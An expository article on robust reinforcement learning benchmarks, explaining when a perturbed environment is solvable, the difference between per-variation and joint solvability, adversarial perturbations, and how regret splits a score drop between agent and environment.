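# Whether a perturbed environment in a robust reinforcement learning benchmark can be solved, and how to find out

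## Environments, perturbations and robustness scores

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most experiments take place in simulators, where, for example, a two-legged figure learns to walk or a robot arm learns to open a door. An agent that has mastered one simulated environment often does badly when a detail changes, such as the weight of its torso or the friction of the floor. Robust RL is the study of agents that keep performing under such changes. A robust RL benchmark is a standard set of tasks and changes to them, on which researchers compare learning methods. Each change yields a score, which usually falls as the change grows.

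If an agent's score falls when the environment is perturbed, the agent may have acted badly, or the perturbation may have made a good score impossible. To tell which, we need to know whether the perturbed environment is solvable, meaning roughly that some policy can still reach a score that counts as good enough.

### The decision process

The standard model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it, for tasks of limited length, as a list of five items, (S, A, T, P⁰, r⁰). S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which for a walking robot means the positions and velocities of its body parts. A is the set of actions, such as the torques the motors can apply. T, the horizon, is the number of steps in one attempt, or episode. P⁰ describes the dynamics, with P⁰ₜ(s′ | s, a) being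 the probability that taking action a in state s at step t leads to state s′. r⁰ assigns a reward to each step, such as the distance gained. The superscript zero marks the unperturbed environment. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and since both the dynamics and the policy may involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return:

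J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, J(π) is the probability of success. Many papers let the episode run without limit and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, which keeps the sum finite.

Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, that does not reveal the full state. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds the probability O(x | s) of observing x in state s. Acting well may require memory, so in general a policy chooses each action based on everything the agent has observed so far.

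### The robust objective

Let θ stand for one complete setting of everything a benchmark can change in an environment, say a torso mass of 5 and a floor friction of 0.7. Each such setting is a variation, θ₀ is the unperturbed one, and J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in variation θ. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest J(π, θ₀). Robust RL takes a whole set Θ of variations and looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

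max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of J(π, θ) ]

Suppose one policy scores 90 on a normal floor and 30 on an icy one, while another scores 60 and 55. The first has the higher average, 60 against 57.5, but the second is better under the robust objective because its worst score is higher, 55 against 30. The idea goes back to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui on decision processes with uncertain dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still states the classical objective in this form, with a set of possible dynamics in place of Θ.

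The formula can be read in two ways. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a static reading, in which the dynamics stay the same from step to step, from a dynamic one, in which an adversary picks new dynamics at every step after seeing the state and the action. Both give the same worst case if the adversary can choose independently for every state and action. Real perturbations seldom allow this because, for example, a heavy torso is equally heavy in every state. A variation θ is static even when it describes something random, such as the level of sensor noise.

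### What benchmarks change

Gu and colleagues describe the agent and environment as a loop that can be disturbed at several points. Interference may distort the environment's state before it reaches the agent, or the agent's action before the motors carry it out. The environment itself may also differ from the original.

To imitate faulty sensors, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) distorts observations by making sensors freeze at their last value. At the middle of its three difficulty levels, this happens with probability 0.05 and lasts 5 steps. Gu and colleagues distort actions, which imitates faulty motors. They add random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, to the commands of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, so that its movement differs from the one the policy chose. They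 also add noise to the reward the agent receives. This case differs from the others because their objective still counts the true reward, so the noise can mislead learning but does not lower the score a good policy could reach.

Other perturbations act on the world itself. A change of dynamics alters the physics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) used three pole lengths for robust training on a pole-balancing cart and three different ones for the test. A change of layout moves or adds objects. In one robot-arm task, Gu and colleagues change the distance between the arm and its table, or add a second arm that gets in the first one's way. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, generates clutter at different levels of complexity.

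Perturbations can also affect timing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delay each action by n steps before the simulator executes it, with n as high as 20, and delay observations and rewards in the same way. An action that is right for step t may be wrong by the time it takes effect.

This way of sorting perturbations also works outside robotics. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that call software tools, groups its perturbations by the elements of the POMDP.

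Several recent benchmarks let users mix perturbations. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates between one and five robot hands at a piano. Users can combine noise in observations, actions and rewards with changes in gravity, friction and the starting position of the hands, and give each its own distribution, magnitude and frequency. In tests with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, perturbing actions and hand positions lowered performance the most, while changing gravity and friction generally did less harm. This ranking holds only for the magnitudes tested, because there is no common unit for comparing the size of a change in gravity with the size of motor noise.

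### How benchmarks set the strength

Researchers must decide how far to move each parameter. Mankowitz and colleagues say researchers commonly use domain knowledge to select both the training variations and the unseen test environments by hand. Researchers also copy choices from earlier papers. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) perturbs torso mass and friction because Pinto and colleagues did so in 2017, and it explains that researchers who borrow their parameters cannot pick ones that favor their own method. Borrowing makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't show that the perturbed task can still be solved.

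The real-world RL suite, which researchers at Google Research and DeepMind published in 2020, adds adjustable difficulties to simulated tasks such as walking. They include delays, noise, faulty sensors, altered body dimensions and irrelevant extra inputs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first varied the difficulties separately and measured how two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, coped. From those trials they put together three combined levels. At the easy level actions and observations arrive 3 steps late and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The medium level has 6 steps and 0.3, and the hard level 9 steps and 1.0. The length of the cart's pole, normally 1, varies between 0.9 and 1.1 at the easy level and between 0.5 and 2.3 at the hard one. Taken one at a time, the easy difficulties had left the algorithms close to their best scores. Together they did not, as the mean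 returns of D4PG show:

| Level | Cart and pole | Two-legged walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |

The agents had trained in the perturbed environments, so unfamiliarity does not explain these numbers. The levels were named according to how two particular algorithms performed, so the names reflect how hard the task was for those algorithms and only indirectly how hard it is in general.

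RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite of 2024, concentrates on dynamics and offers six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each task, Zouitine and colleagues supply fixed ranges for physical parameters such as mass and friction, based on experiments in earlier papers. In the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16, with a reference value of 8.32. For a four-legged robot called Ant, it ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, and the upper end is about nine times the reference value of 0.33. The evaluation runs the policy at every point of an evenly spaced grid over the ranges. The lowest result is the worst-case score, and the mean is the average score.

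These two scores can point in opposite directions. RARL, a method that trains the agent against an adversary pushing the robot about, did better than the non-robust algorithm TD3 in the worst case and worse than it on average, though results varied a great deal between runs. RRLS also rescales its scores:

normalised score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

Here v is the raw score of the method under test. TD3, trained only on the reference setting, always scores 0, and M2TD3, a robust algorithm, always scores 1. The scale shows how a method compares with these two, but not the best score that a variation allows. Methods can score above 1. Domain randomisation, which trains on random draws from the parameter ranges, reached 1.68 on the average score.

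Robust-Gymnasium, from 2025, is the broadest of these benchmarks, with more than sixty tasks from eleven families. Users choose what to disturb, how much, how often, and whether to do so only in testing or in training as well. In one of Gu and colleagues' example settings, gravity varies at random between 9.81, its value on Earth, and 19.82, about twice that, while wind strength varies between 0.8 and 1.2. In another, an attack on the agent comes every 50 or every 100 steps, and the more frequent attack does more damage. With PPO on HalfCheetah, scores dropped quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agent had trained without noise.

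The disturbance can also be adversarial. In one experiment, a large language model received the current state and reward and returned a falsified state for the agent to act on. This lowered PPO's performance more than random noise drawn from the same range. Gu and colleagues suggest grading tasks as harder when the disturbance is adversarial rather than random and when the robot has more joints. Both criteria are reasonable guides to how hard a task will be for a learning algorithm, but they don't indicate the highest score still achievable under the disturbance.

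### A robot in a corridor

In a much smaller task, a robot stands at one end of a corridor and must make 6 successful forward moves within 10 steps. At each step it can try to move forward or wait. Each time it tries to move, it slips and stays put with probability p, independently of its other attempts. The reward is 1 if the robot makes all 6 moves in time and 0 otherwise, so J(π, θ) is the probability of success.

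The task is a Markov decision process whose state consists of two numbers, the successful moves so far and the steps left. Its only changeable parameter is the slip probability p, the probability that an attempted move fails, so each variation θ is a value of p. In the unperturbed variation, θ₀, p = 0.1. A benchmark would perturb the corridor by raising p and record how often the robot still succeeded.

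On the humanoid in the real-world RL suite, DMPO averaged 1.3 at the easy level and D4PG averaged 103, so DMPO's low score was not the highest the environment allowed. At the medium and hard levels, neither algorithm averaged more than 1.4. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that users can adjust the actuator delay to make a task's difficulty anything "from slight to impossible". When a score collapses at a strong perturbation, the score alone doesn't establish whether any policy could have done better.

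## What it means for a variation to be solvable

Whether an agent could have done better in a perturbed environment depends on the best score that the environment allows. This best achievable score, V*(θ), is the highest expected return that any permitted policy can reach in variation θ:

V*(θ) = max over π in Π of J(π, θ)

Here Π is the set of permitted policies. A variation is solvable if V*(θ) is at least λ, the score that counts as good enough, and unsolvable otherwise.

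Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call such a variation λ-feasible. A best response to θ, written BR(θ), is a policy with the highest expected return in that variation, and θ is λ-feasible if its best response reaches at least λ. The feasible set contains all such variations:

F^λ = { θ in Θ : J(BR(θ), θ) ≥ λ }

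Since J(BR(θ), θ) equals V*(θ), "solvable" and "λ-feasible" mean the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to fetch a bowl from a left cabinet, a middle cabinet or a locked right one, and λ is 1. The left and middle cabinets give feasible variations, although the middle one is harder to reach. With the bowl in the locked cabinet, no policy can score 1, so that variation is infeasible.

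### The threshold and the time limit

In the corridor task, the best policy is to try to move at every step. A slip costs no more than waiting, so an attempt never does harm. In 10 steps the robot makes 10 attempts, of which at least 6 must succeed:

V*(p) = Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) · (1 − p)^k · p^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 10 attempts succeed. The same formula with 8 or 15 in place of 10 gives the best achievable score for other time limits:

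| Slip probability p | 8 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.552 | 0.850 | 0.996 |
| 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.633 | 0.966 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.377 | 0.849 |

With 10 steps and λ = 0.8, the corridor is solvable at p = 0.3 but not at p = 0.4. The threshold is about p = 0.327. Lowering λ to 0.6 makes the corridor solvable at p = 0.4 too. Raising λ to 0.999 makes even the unperturbed corridor unsolvable, because its best achievable score is 0.998.

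Solvability depends just as much on the horizon. At λ = 0.8, all four slip probabilities in the table are solvable with 15 steps, but only p = 0.1 is solvable with 8. Discounting works like a softer time limit because later rewards count for less. Researchers often treat 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest average return that one would expect in deployment from an agent that acted optimally in each variation. They describe two situations in which it makes sense to disregard variations below this threshold. A developer may know that the real environment allows a score of at least λ, so a variation with a lower V*(θ) cannot be the real one. Or the developer may have no preference about what the agent does below λ. For example, where a warehouse robot drives may matter only if there is a valid path to its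 shelf.

A threshold can also be too low to rule out any variation. In Lava World, a grid task from the same paper, the agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and looks for a goal that it cannot see. It loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal, for at most 20 steps. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15, even if the goal is there. Lanier and colleagues set λ to −10, which makes goals on the platform feasible and goals in the lava infeasible. With λ = −20, every goal would be feasible, because an agent that stood still for the whole episode would score −20.

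For a benchmark with many tasks, defining λ as a share of the unperturbed score, such as 80% of V*(θ₀), makes tasks easier to compare. Chen and colleagues report some of their results as shares. One robot policy kept 0.95 of its unperturbed performance at the strongest change of gravity they measured, and 0.33 at the strongest image blur. Shares stop making sense when returns can be negative. Lanier and colleagues used absolute thresholds, which for the HalfCheetah runner were −1000, 0 and 1000.

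### Weaker and stronger conditions

A variation can be unsolvable even if its goal is reachable. The corridor robot can reach the far end at any slip probability below 1, but at p = 0.9 the best policy succeeds in only about one episode in 6,800. Finding an open path on a map is therefore enough to prove a variation solvable only if moves are deterministic, the path is short enough for the time limit, and the agent can tell where it is.

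Reachability is also easier to decide. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) deals with sets of environments that have the same states but different dynamics. Deciding whether the goal can be reached at all is in NL, a class of problems that need very little memory. Deciding whether one policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

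An action sequence that works for one random seed also doesn't prove that a variation is solvable. A simulator generates its chance events from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same events. At p = 0.5, ten attempts in the corridor succeed for about 38% of seeds, so anyone who tries a few seeds will soon see a success, although the variation is unsolvable at λ = 0.8. Choosing the actions with hindsight is even more misleading. If the task is to call a coin toss, for every seed one of the calls is right, but V* is 0.5 because the policy has to call before the coin lands.

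This changes if the variation includes the seed. Chen and colleagues specify a perturbation by its source, the factor it changes, its mode, its magnitude, how often the simulator redraws it, an optional schedule and a seed. If every test episode repeated the same draws, a policy that had memorised them would count as a best response, and V* in the coin task would be 1. Anyone making a claim about solvability therefore has to state whether θ includes the random draws or J averages over them.

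A variation can be solvable even if no current algorithm can learn it, because V*(θ) is a maximum over policies, including those that are hard to find. Suppose a door opens with a six-digit code and the agent earns a reward only for entering the right one. For any fixed code, the policy that types it succeeds every time, so the variation is solvable. But a learner that tries one code after another needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Lanier and colleagues similarly describe feasible variations as those where an agent could reach the required reward "given enough training resources".

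Safety adds a further condition. In tasks with safety limits, Chen and colleagues attach a cost to each step and require the expected total cost to stay within a budget d:

V*(θ, d) = max of J(π, θ) over policies π with E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

The budget can only rule policies out, so V*(θ, d) is never higher than V*(θ). In one task, a robot arm opens a drawer, and the cost relates to its joint limits. DR-PPO, which combines PPO with domain randomisation, reached a performance of 99.6% but exceeded the budget in every episode. SPiDR-PPO, a method designed for safety, matched that performance and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. DR-PPO's result shows that a high score is possible, but not whether a safe policy can achieve one. SPiDR-PPO's result comes much closer to showing that one can, though it would still fail a requirement that every episode be safe.

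### Which policies are permitted

V*(θ) depends on what the agent may observe, remember and compute. Allowing more policies cannot lower it, so a task that is solvable for an agent with noisy sensors is also solvable, all else equal, for one that sees the full state. The reverse does not hold, because noise can make a task unsolvable without blocking any path to the goal.

A robot stands at a fork in the road and may choose a side once per episode. The goal is on the left or the right with equal probability. A lamp signals the correct side, but at each step its signal is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other steps. Let the required success probability λ be 0.8. Both roads are always open, so an agent that sees the full state, including the position of the goal, can always succeed. An agent that sees only the lamp and has to choose at once succeeds with probability at most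 0.7, so the variation is unsolvable for that agent.

Memory and time can make up for some of the noise. If the robot watches the lamp for five steps and follows the majority of the signals, it is right with probability 0.837, and the variation is solvable again. Three steps would give only 0.784. A policy without memory that applies the same rule to the current signal at every step can't do better than 0.7, however long it waits. If the lamp is wrong half the time, its signal carries no information, and no policy can do better than 0.5. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an adversary makes both states of a two-state game look the same. The agents can't learn anything more about the true state even from a complete record of past observations and actions.

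*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) formally defines stationary and history-dependent policies. A stationary policy maps the current state to a distribution over actions, while a history-dependent policy maps the whole history s₀, a₀, …, sₜ to such a distribution. An agent needs history to handle delays, just as it does to handle partial observation. If commands take three steps to arrive, the agent has to allow for the three it has sent that have not yet arrived, which the current observation may not show.

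Some benchmarks' formal definitions do not permit memory. In the model behind Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues let the policy depend only on the step number and the current state as the agent sees it, after any distortion. The best policy of this kind may score lower than the best agent with a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next. A variation can therefore be solvable for only some of the agents being compared.

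Limits on computation restrict the permitted policies further. A robot that has to issue a command every 20 milliseconds cannot use a policy that needs a second to decide. A policy can also need too much memory to be practical. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) shows that a single policy that works in every environment in a set may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. If Π has no limit on memory, such a policy proves solvability even when no real robot could store it.

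A sensible Π for comparing learning algorithms is the set of policies limited to the observations, actions and decision time that all the tested agents share. If the agents differ in memory, the comparison needs a separate V*(θ) for each kind of agent.

### One policy for each variation, or one for all

So far, each variation has had its own best policy. Under the robust objective, one policy has to cope with the whole set Θ without being told which variation it faces. This is a stricter condition, and the difference lies in the order of "for every" and "there is":

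- Each variation is solvable: for every θ in Θ there is a policy π with J(π, θ) ≥ λ.
- The set is jointly solvable: there is a policy π with J(π, θ) ≥ λ for every θ in Θ.

If a set is jointly solvable, each of its variations is solvable, because the shared policy works in all of them. A small example shows that the converse is false.

Suppose a goal lies behind one of two closed doors that look the same, and the agent may open only one. In variation θ_L the goal is behind the left door, so the policy "open the left door" succeeds with probability 1, as does "open the right door" in variation θ_R, where the goal is behind the right door. Both variations are therefore solvable at any threshold up to 1.

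Suppose a single policy doesn't know where the goal is and opens the left door with probability q. Its success probability is q in θ_L and 1 − q in θ_R. These add up to 1, so the smaller one is at most 0.5, which it reaches when q = 0.5. The pair is therefore not jointly solvable at λ = 0.8. If the agent gets a second attempt, it can open the left door and then, if the goal isn't there, the right one. This policy always succeeds, so the pair becomes jointly solvable.

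With only one attempt, it helps to act at random. A policy that always opens the left door scores 1 in θ_L and 0 in θ_R, so its worst score is 0, against 0.5 for the coin toss. Both policies average 0.5 over the two variations, so a benchmark that reports only averages gives them the same score. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, study the general problem for finite sets of environments and define the value of a set as the highest success probability that one policy can guarantee in all of them. If the value is 1, deterministic policies can reach it or come arbitrarily close. If it is below 1, the best policy may have to randomise.

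Chatterjee and colleagues also describe an algorithm that approximates this value to any precision, though its memory use can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. No algorithm can solve the corresponding problem for every POMDP.

The same situation occurs in research on generating training environments. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) uses two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart but that require different behaviour. The agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. A policy made for one maze scores 1 there, but a policy for both can guarantee an expected score of at most 0. A policy that achieves this guarantee has a regret, V*(θ) − J(π, θ), of 1 in each maze. The paper calls this irreducible regret because no further training can remove it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*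 (2025) attributes it to levels that have no optimal policy in common. Regret compares a policy with the best one for a single variation, so it can overstate the avoidable error of an agent that cannot tell which variation it is in.

Lava World has the same feature. For any fixed goal on the platform, the best response is to walk straight to it, even though the agent can't see it. An agent that has to be ready for every platform goal must search, losing a point with each step. So one policy may not be able to reach −10 for all the platform goals, even though each is feasible at λ = −10.

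The difference between the two conditions depends on how much the agent can find out in time. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a 52-card deck with one card missing. The agent can look at the top card, after which the deck is reshuffled, or end the game by naming the missing card. Each of the 52 variations has a trivial solution, which is to name its missing card immediately. A single policy can solve all of them with probability 1 by looking until it has seen 51 different cards and then naming the remaining one, which takes about 230 looks on average. With only 20 looks, the agent would leave at least 32 cards unseen and could do little better than guess.

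If the deck instead has a duplicate card, the agent can look many times and name the card that came up most often. Its chance of success gets closer to 1 the longer it looks, but never reaches it. In such cases, the "max" in the definition of the best score has to be a supremum, the smallest number that no policy exceeds. At λ = 1, the definition of solvable must then specify whether the supremum or an actual policy has to reach the threshold. The two requirements are equivalent for reaching a goal in a single finite MDP because an optimal policy exists, as *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out.

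In robotics, the agent may not know the position of a fixed obstacle. Van der Vegt and colleagues treat this as the same kind of problem, and they observe that the agent's knowledge can only grow, because an environment it has ruled out stays ruled out. In the corridor, the agent doesn't need to find out anything, because trying to move at every step is best for every slip probability. At λ = 0.8, all variations up to p = 0.327 are therefore jointly solvable. A heavier torso is probably between these two cases, since an agent with memory may detect the extra weight within a few steps and adjust, unless it falls before then.

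### Which condition fits which claim

The condition to check depends on the claim that a benchmark result is meant to support:

| Claim | Condition to check |
|---|---|
| An agent that trained in θ should have scored at least λ there | θ is solvable with the agent's observations, memory and time to decide |
| An agent that receives θ as an input should have scored at least λ throughout Θ | Every θ in Θ is solvable |
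| One policy should have scored at least λ throughout Θ without receiving θ | Θ is jointly solvable |
| A safe agent should have scored at least λ in θ | θ is solvable within the cost budget |

Joint solvability matters for many robustness scores because they test a single policy across perturbations. Chen and colleagues freeze each policy after training and test it on the same grid of perturbations. The worst-case score in RRLS also comes from a single policy. Even if each point on such a grid is solvable on its own, a worst-case score below λ may be the best that one policy can achieve. In the example of two doors with one attempt, the best possible worst-case score is 0.5.

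Joint solvability does not guarantee that an agent could have learned the shared policy from its training data. Suppose an agent with two attempts at the doors trains only in episodes where the goal is on the left. It learns to open the left door and never practises what to do when the goal isn't there. If it fails when the goal moves to the right, a better policy existed, but nothing in its training favoured it.

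### Adversaries that react to the agent

In some tests, an adversary chooses the perturbation during the episode in response to what the agent does. If the designers fix the adversary's rule before the test, the rule is part of the environment, so θ includes it and V*(θ) has its usual meaning. This applies to the large language model that gave agents false states in Gu and colleagues' experiment, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. A fixed adversary can be easy to beat. If it always swaps left and right, for example, the agent's best response is to swap them back.

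For an adversary that adapts to each policy, the robust objective applies again, with the adversary's permitted rules ν in place of the variations:

V_adv = max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ]

The task is solvable against such an adversary if V_adv is at least λ, and V_adv depends on when the adversary chooses and what it knows. Suppose the agent has two attempts in the two-door example. If the adversary hides the goal once, before the episode, the agent can always succeed. If it hides the goal afresh before each attempt, without knowing which door the agent will open, each attempt succeeds with probability at most 0.5, so the agent succeeds at least once with probability at most 0.75. If it can move the goal after the agent has picked a door, the agent never succeeds. With λ = 0.8, the task is solvable only against the adversary that hides the goal once.

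*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that repeats indefinitely. The agent keeps returning to a choice between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to −1. If the hidden assignment stays fixed, the agent can choose at random once, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. Its expected return is γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.8 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the adversary can reassign the rewards at every visit, past results don't help the agent, and the best expected return it can guarantee is 0.

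Both kinds of uncertainty occur in practice. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) describe a delivery drone that drifts off course. A dented blade causes drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind causes drift with a probability that keeps changing. Bovy and colleagues prove that static and dynamic uncertainty can give different values when the agent sees only part of the state, and that the value can also depend on whether the agent or the adversary moves first. A benchmark with noisy or incomplete observations therefore has to specify the kind of uncertainty and the order of moves before anyone can say whether its tasks are solvable.

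An adversary can also falsify the agent's observations without changing the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns nothing once the adversary misreports the states. A policy that acts at random still earns something, because it ignores the reports. The paper limits the adversary to reporting states from a set B(s), usually close to the true state s, because the problem can become trivial if the adversary may report any state. Enlarging B(s) can only lower V_adv or leave it unchanged, just as raising the slip probability can only lower V* in the corridor or leave it unchanged.

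Whether a variation is solvable can depend on whether the agent and the adversary have memory. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) computes values for a short version of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions and two similar starting screens that the adversary could pass off as each other. The value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both the agent and the adversary had memory, and about 0.759 when neither did. With λ = 0.8, the game under attack is therefore solvable when both have memory but not when neither does. In a two-decision game constructed in the same paper, giving both sides memory instead lowered the value from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary could adapt its reports to the agent's first action.

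They also prove that, in some of these problems, no policy, even one with memory, is best for every starting state. The definition of a variation therefore has to include the starting conditions. An agent that is equally likely to start from either Freeway screen faces a different problem from one that always starts from the same screen, even if the adversary has the same powers in both.

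## What a low score shows when solvability is unknown

When an agent's score collapses under a perturbation, researchers commonly conclude that the agent is not robust. Gu and colleagues, for instance, write that their results "highlight the deficiencies of current algorithms". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The agent's score fell when the environment changed from θ₀ to θ.
2. A good policy would have kept that score in θ.
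3. So the agent's policy is not robust.

The experiment establishes the first premise. The second is an assumption about the environment, that some permitted policy can score at least as high in θ as this agent did in θ₀ (V*(θ) ≥ J(π, θ₀)). Running the agent again cannot confirm this, because its score in θ is only a lower bound on V*(θ). In the corridor, the assumption is false for an agent that scores 0.998 at a slip probability of 0.1, because no policy can score above 0.633 at 0.4.

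A low score on an unsolvable variation can still be partly due to the agent. At p = 0.4, no policy can reach the threshold of 0.8, but a policy can score 0.633, so an agent that scores 0.1 has done much worse than it could have. To work out how much of the shortfall is due to the agent and how much to the environment, we need the value of V*(θ), not just whether the variation is solvable.

### Splitting a drop in score

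Regret is V*(θ) − J(π, θ), so an agent's score equals the best achievable score minus its regret. Writing this for θ₀ and for θ and subtracting gives:

J(π, θ₀) − J(π, θ) = [V*(θ₀) − V*(θ)] + [regret(π, θ) − regret(π, θ₀)]

The first bracket is the fall in the best achievable score, which is the same for every agent with the same permitted policies. The second is the increase in how far the agent scores below the best achievable score.

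Suppose an agent can see how slippery the corridor is. At p = 0.1 it always tries to move and scores 0.998. At p = 0.4 it sometimes hesitates and scores 0.55. Its score has dropped by 0.448, of which 0.365 is due to the environment and 0.083 to the agent. The table compares it with the best policy and with two other flawed agents:

| Agent | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | Drop | Due to environment | Due to agent |
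|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to move | 0.998 | 0.633 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0 |
| Hesitates when the floor is slippery | 0.998 | 0.550 | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.083 |
| Always wastes two steps | 0.962 | 0.315 | 0.647 | 0.365 | 0.282 |
| Stays put in 30% of episodes | 0.699 | 0.443 | 0.256 | 0.365 | −0.109 |

The agent that wastes two steps behaves the same way on both floors. Its regret is 0.036 when slips are rare and 0.318 when they are common, because it needs the spare steps on the slippery floor. An increase in regret therefore doesn't imply that the perturbation changed the agent's behaviour.

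The agent that often stays put has the smallest drop of the four, so ranking agents by drop would put it first, even though the best policy beats it on both floors. Its drop is smaller than even the best policy's because it started with a lower score. Its regret shrinks from 0.299 to 0.190, which makes the second bracket negative.

The second bracket can still overstate the agent's fault, because it can include regret that the agent can't avoid when it can't tell which variation it faces. Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret.

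### Averages and worst cases

Benchmarks usually combine many scores into one. If the highest possible score is 0 on three of ten variations and 1 on the other seven, a perfect agent averages 0.7. An agent that averages 0.63 falls 0.37 short of 1, but its own errors account for only 0.07 of that gap. Unsolvable variations do occur in practice. For example, AIProbe, a tool for testing agents, generates some tasks that are infeasible.

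If all agents face the same ten variations, the average still ranks them correctly by mean regret, because the mean of V*(θ) is the same for all of them. But the unsolvable variations shrink the differences between agents. If one agent leads another by 0.2 on each solvable variation, its lead in the average is only 0.14, which is harder to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

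The worst-case score cannot rank agents at all, because it is 0 for both the perfect agent and an agent that never moves. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this kind of criterion in 1951. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) restates the objection, calling the max-min objective "ultra-pessimistic" because it concentrates on cases where every policy does poorly.

A worst-case score slightly above 0 can be more misleading than a tie. Suppose the highest possible score is 1 in nine variations and 0.1 in the tenth. One agent scores 0.95 on each of the nine and 0.05 on the tenth, and another scores 0.3 on each of the nine and 0.08 on the tenth. The second agent ranks higher by worst-case score because it scores 0.03 more in a variation where no agent can do well.

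Savage's alternative was to minimise the worst regret. In the first set of ten variations, the perfect agent's worst regret is 0 and the motionless agent's is 1. The three impossible variations don't affect the worst regret, since every agent has a regret of 0 there. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove a more general result. They assume that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap in reward between the two is wider than the spread of rewards within either. They also assume that some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimising the worst regret then selects such a policy, whereas maximising the worst score may not. The second assumption excludes cases such as the earlier example of two doors and one attempt. Scoring a benchmark by worst regret also requires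 V*(θ) for each variation, which is unknown here.

### Which comparisons survive

Two agents tested on the same variation can be compared without knowing V*(θ), because it cancels:

J(π₁, θ) − J(π₂, θ) = regret(π₂, θ) − regret(π₁, θ)

If one agent scores higher than another, the lower-scoring agent's regret is at least the difference between their scores. This assumes that both agents have the same set of permitted policies. Otherwise, the higher score may come from better sensors or more memory.

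*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides several comparisons of this kind. It tests seven vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, on 40 tasks under 22 perturbations. Each perturbation has three strengths, and each model runs 200 episodes at each strength. The paper measures relative robustness as the success rate under perturbation divided by the unperturbed success rate.

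Under the strongest motion blur, the model π0.5 kept 0.5% of its original 97% success rate, so it almost never succeeded. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its original 95.5%, so it still succeeded roughly 65% of the time. At least that success rate was therefore possible on the blurred tasks, and about 64 of the 96.5 percentage points that π0.5 lost were avoidable. TBD-VLA itself kept 0.5% of its success rate when the benchmark replaced all readings of the arm's position with zeros, while four other models kept roughly what they had at milder levels.

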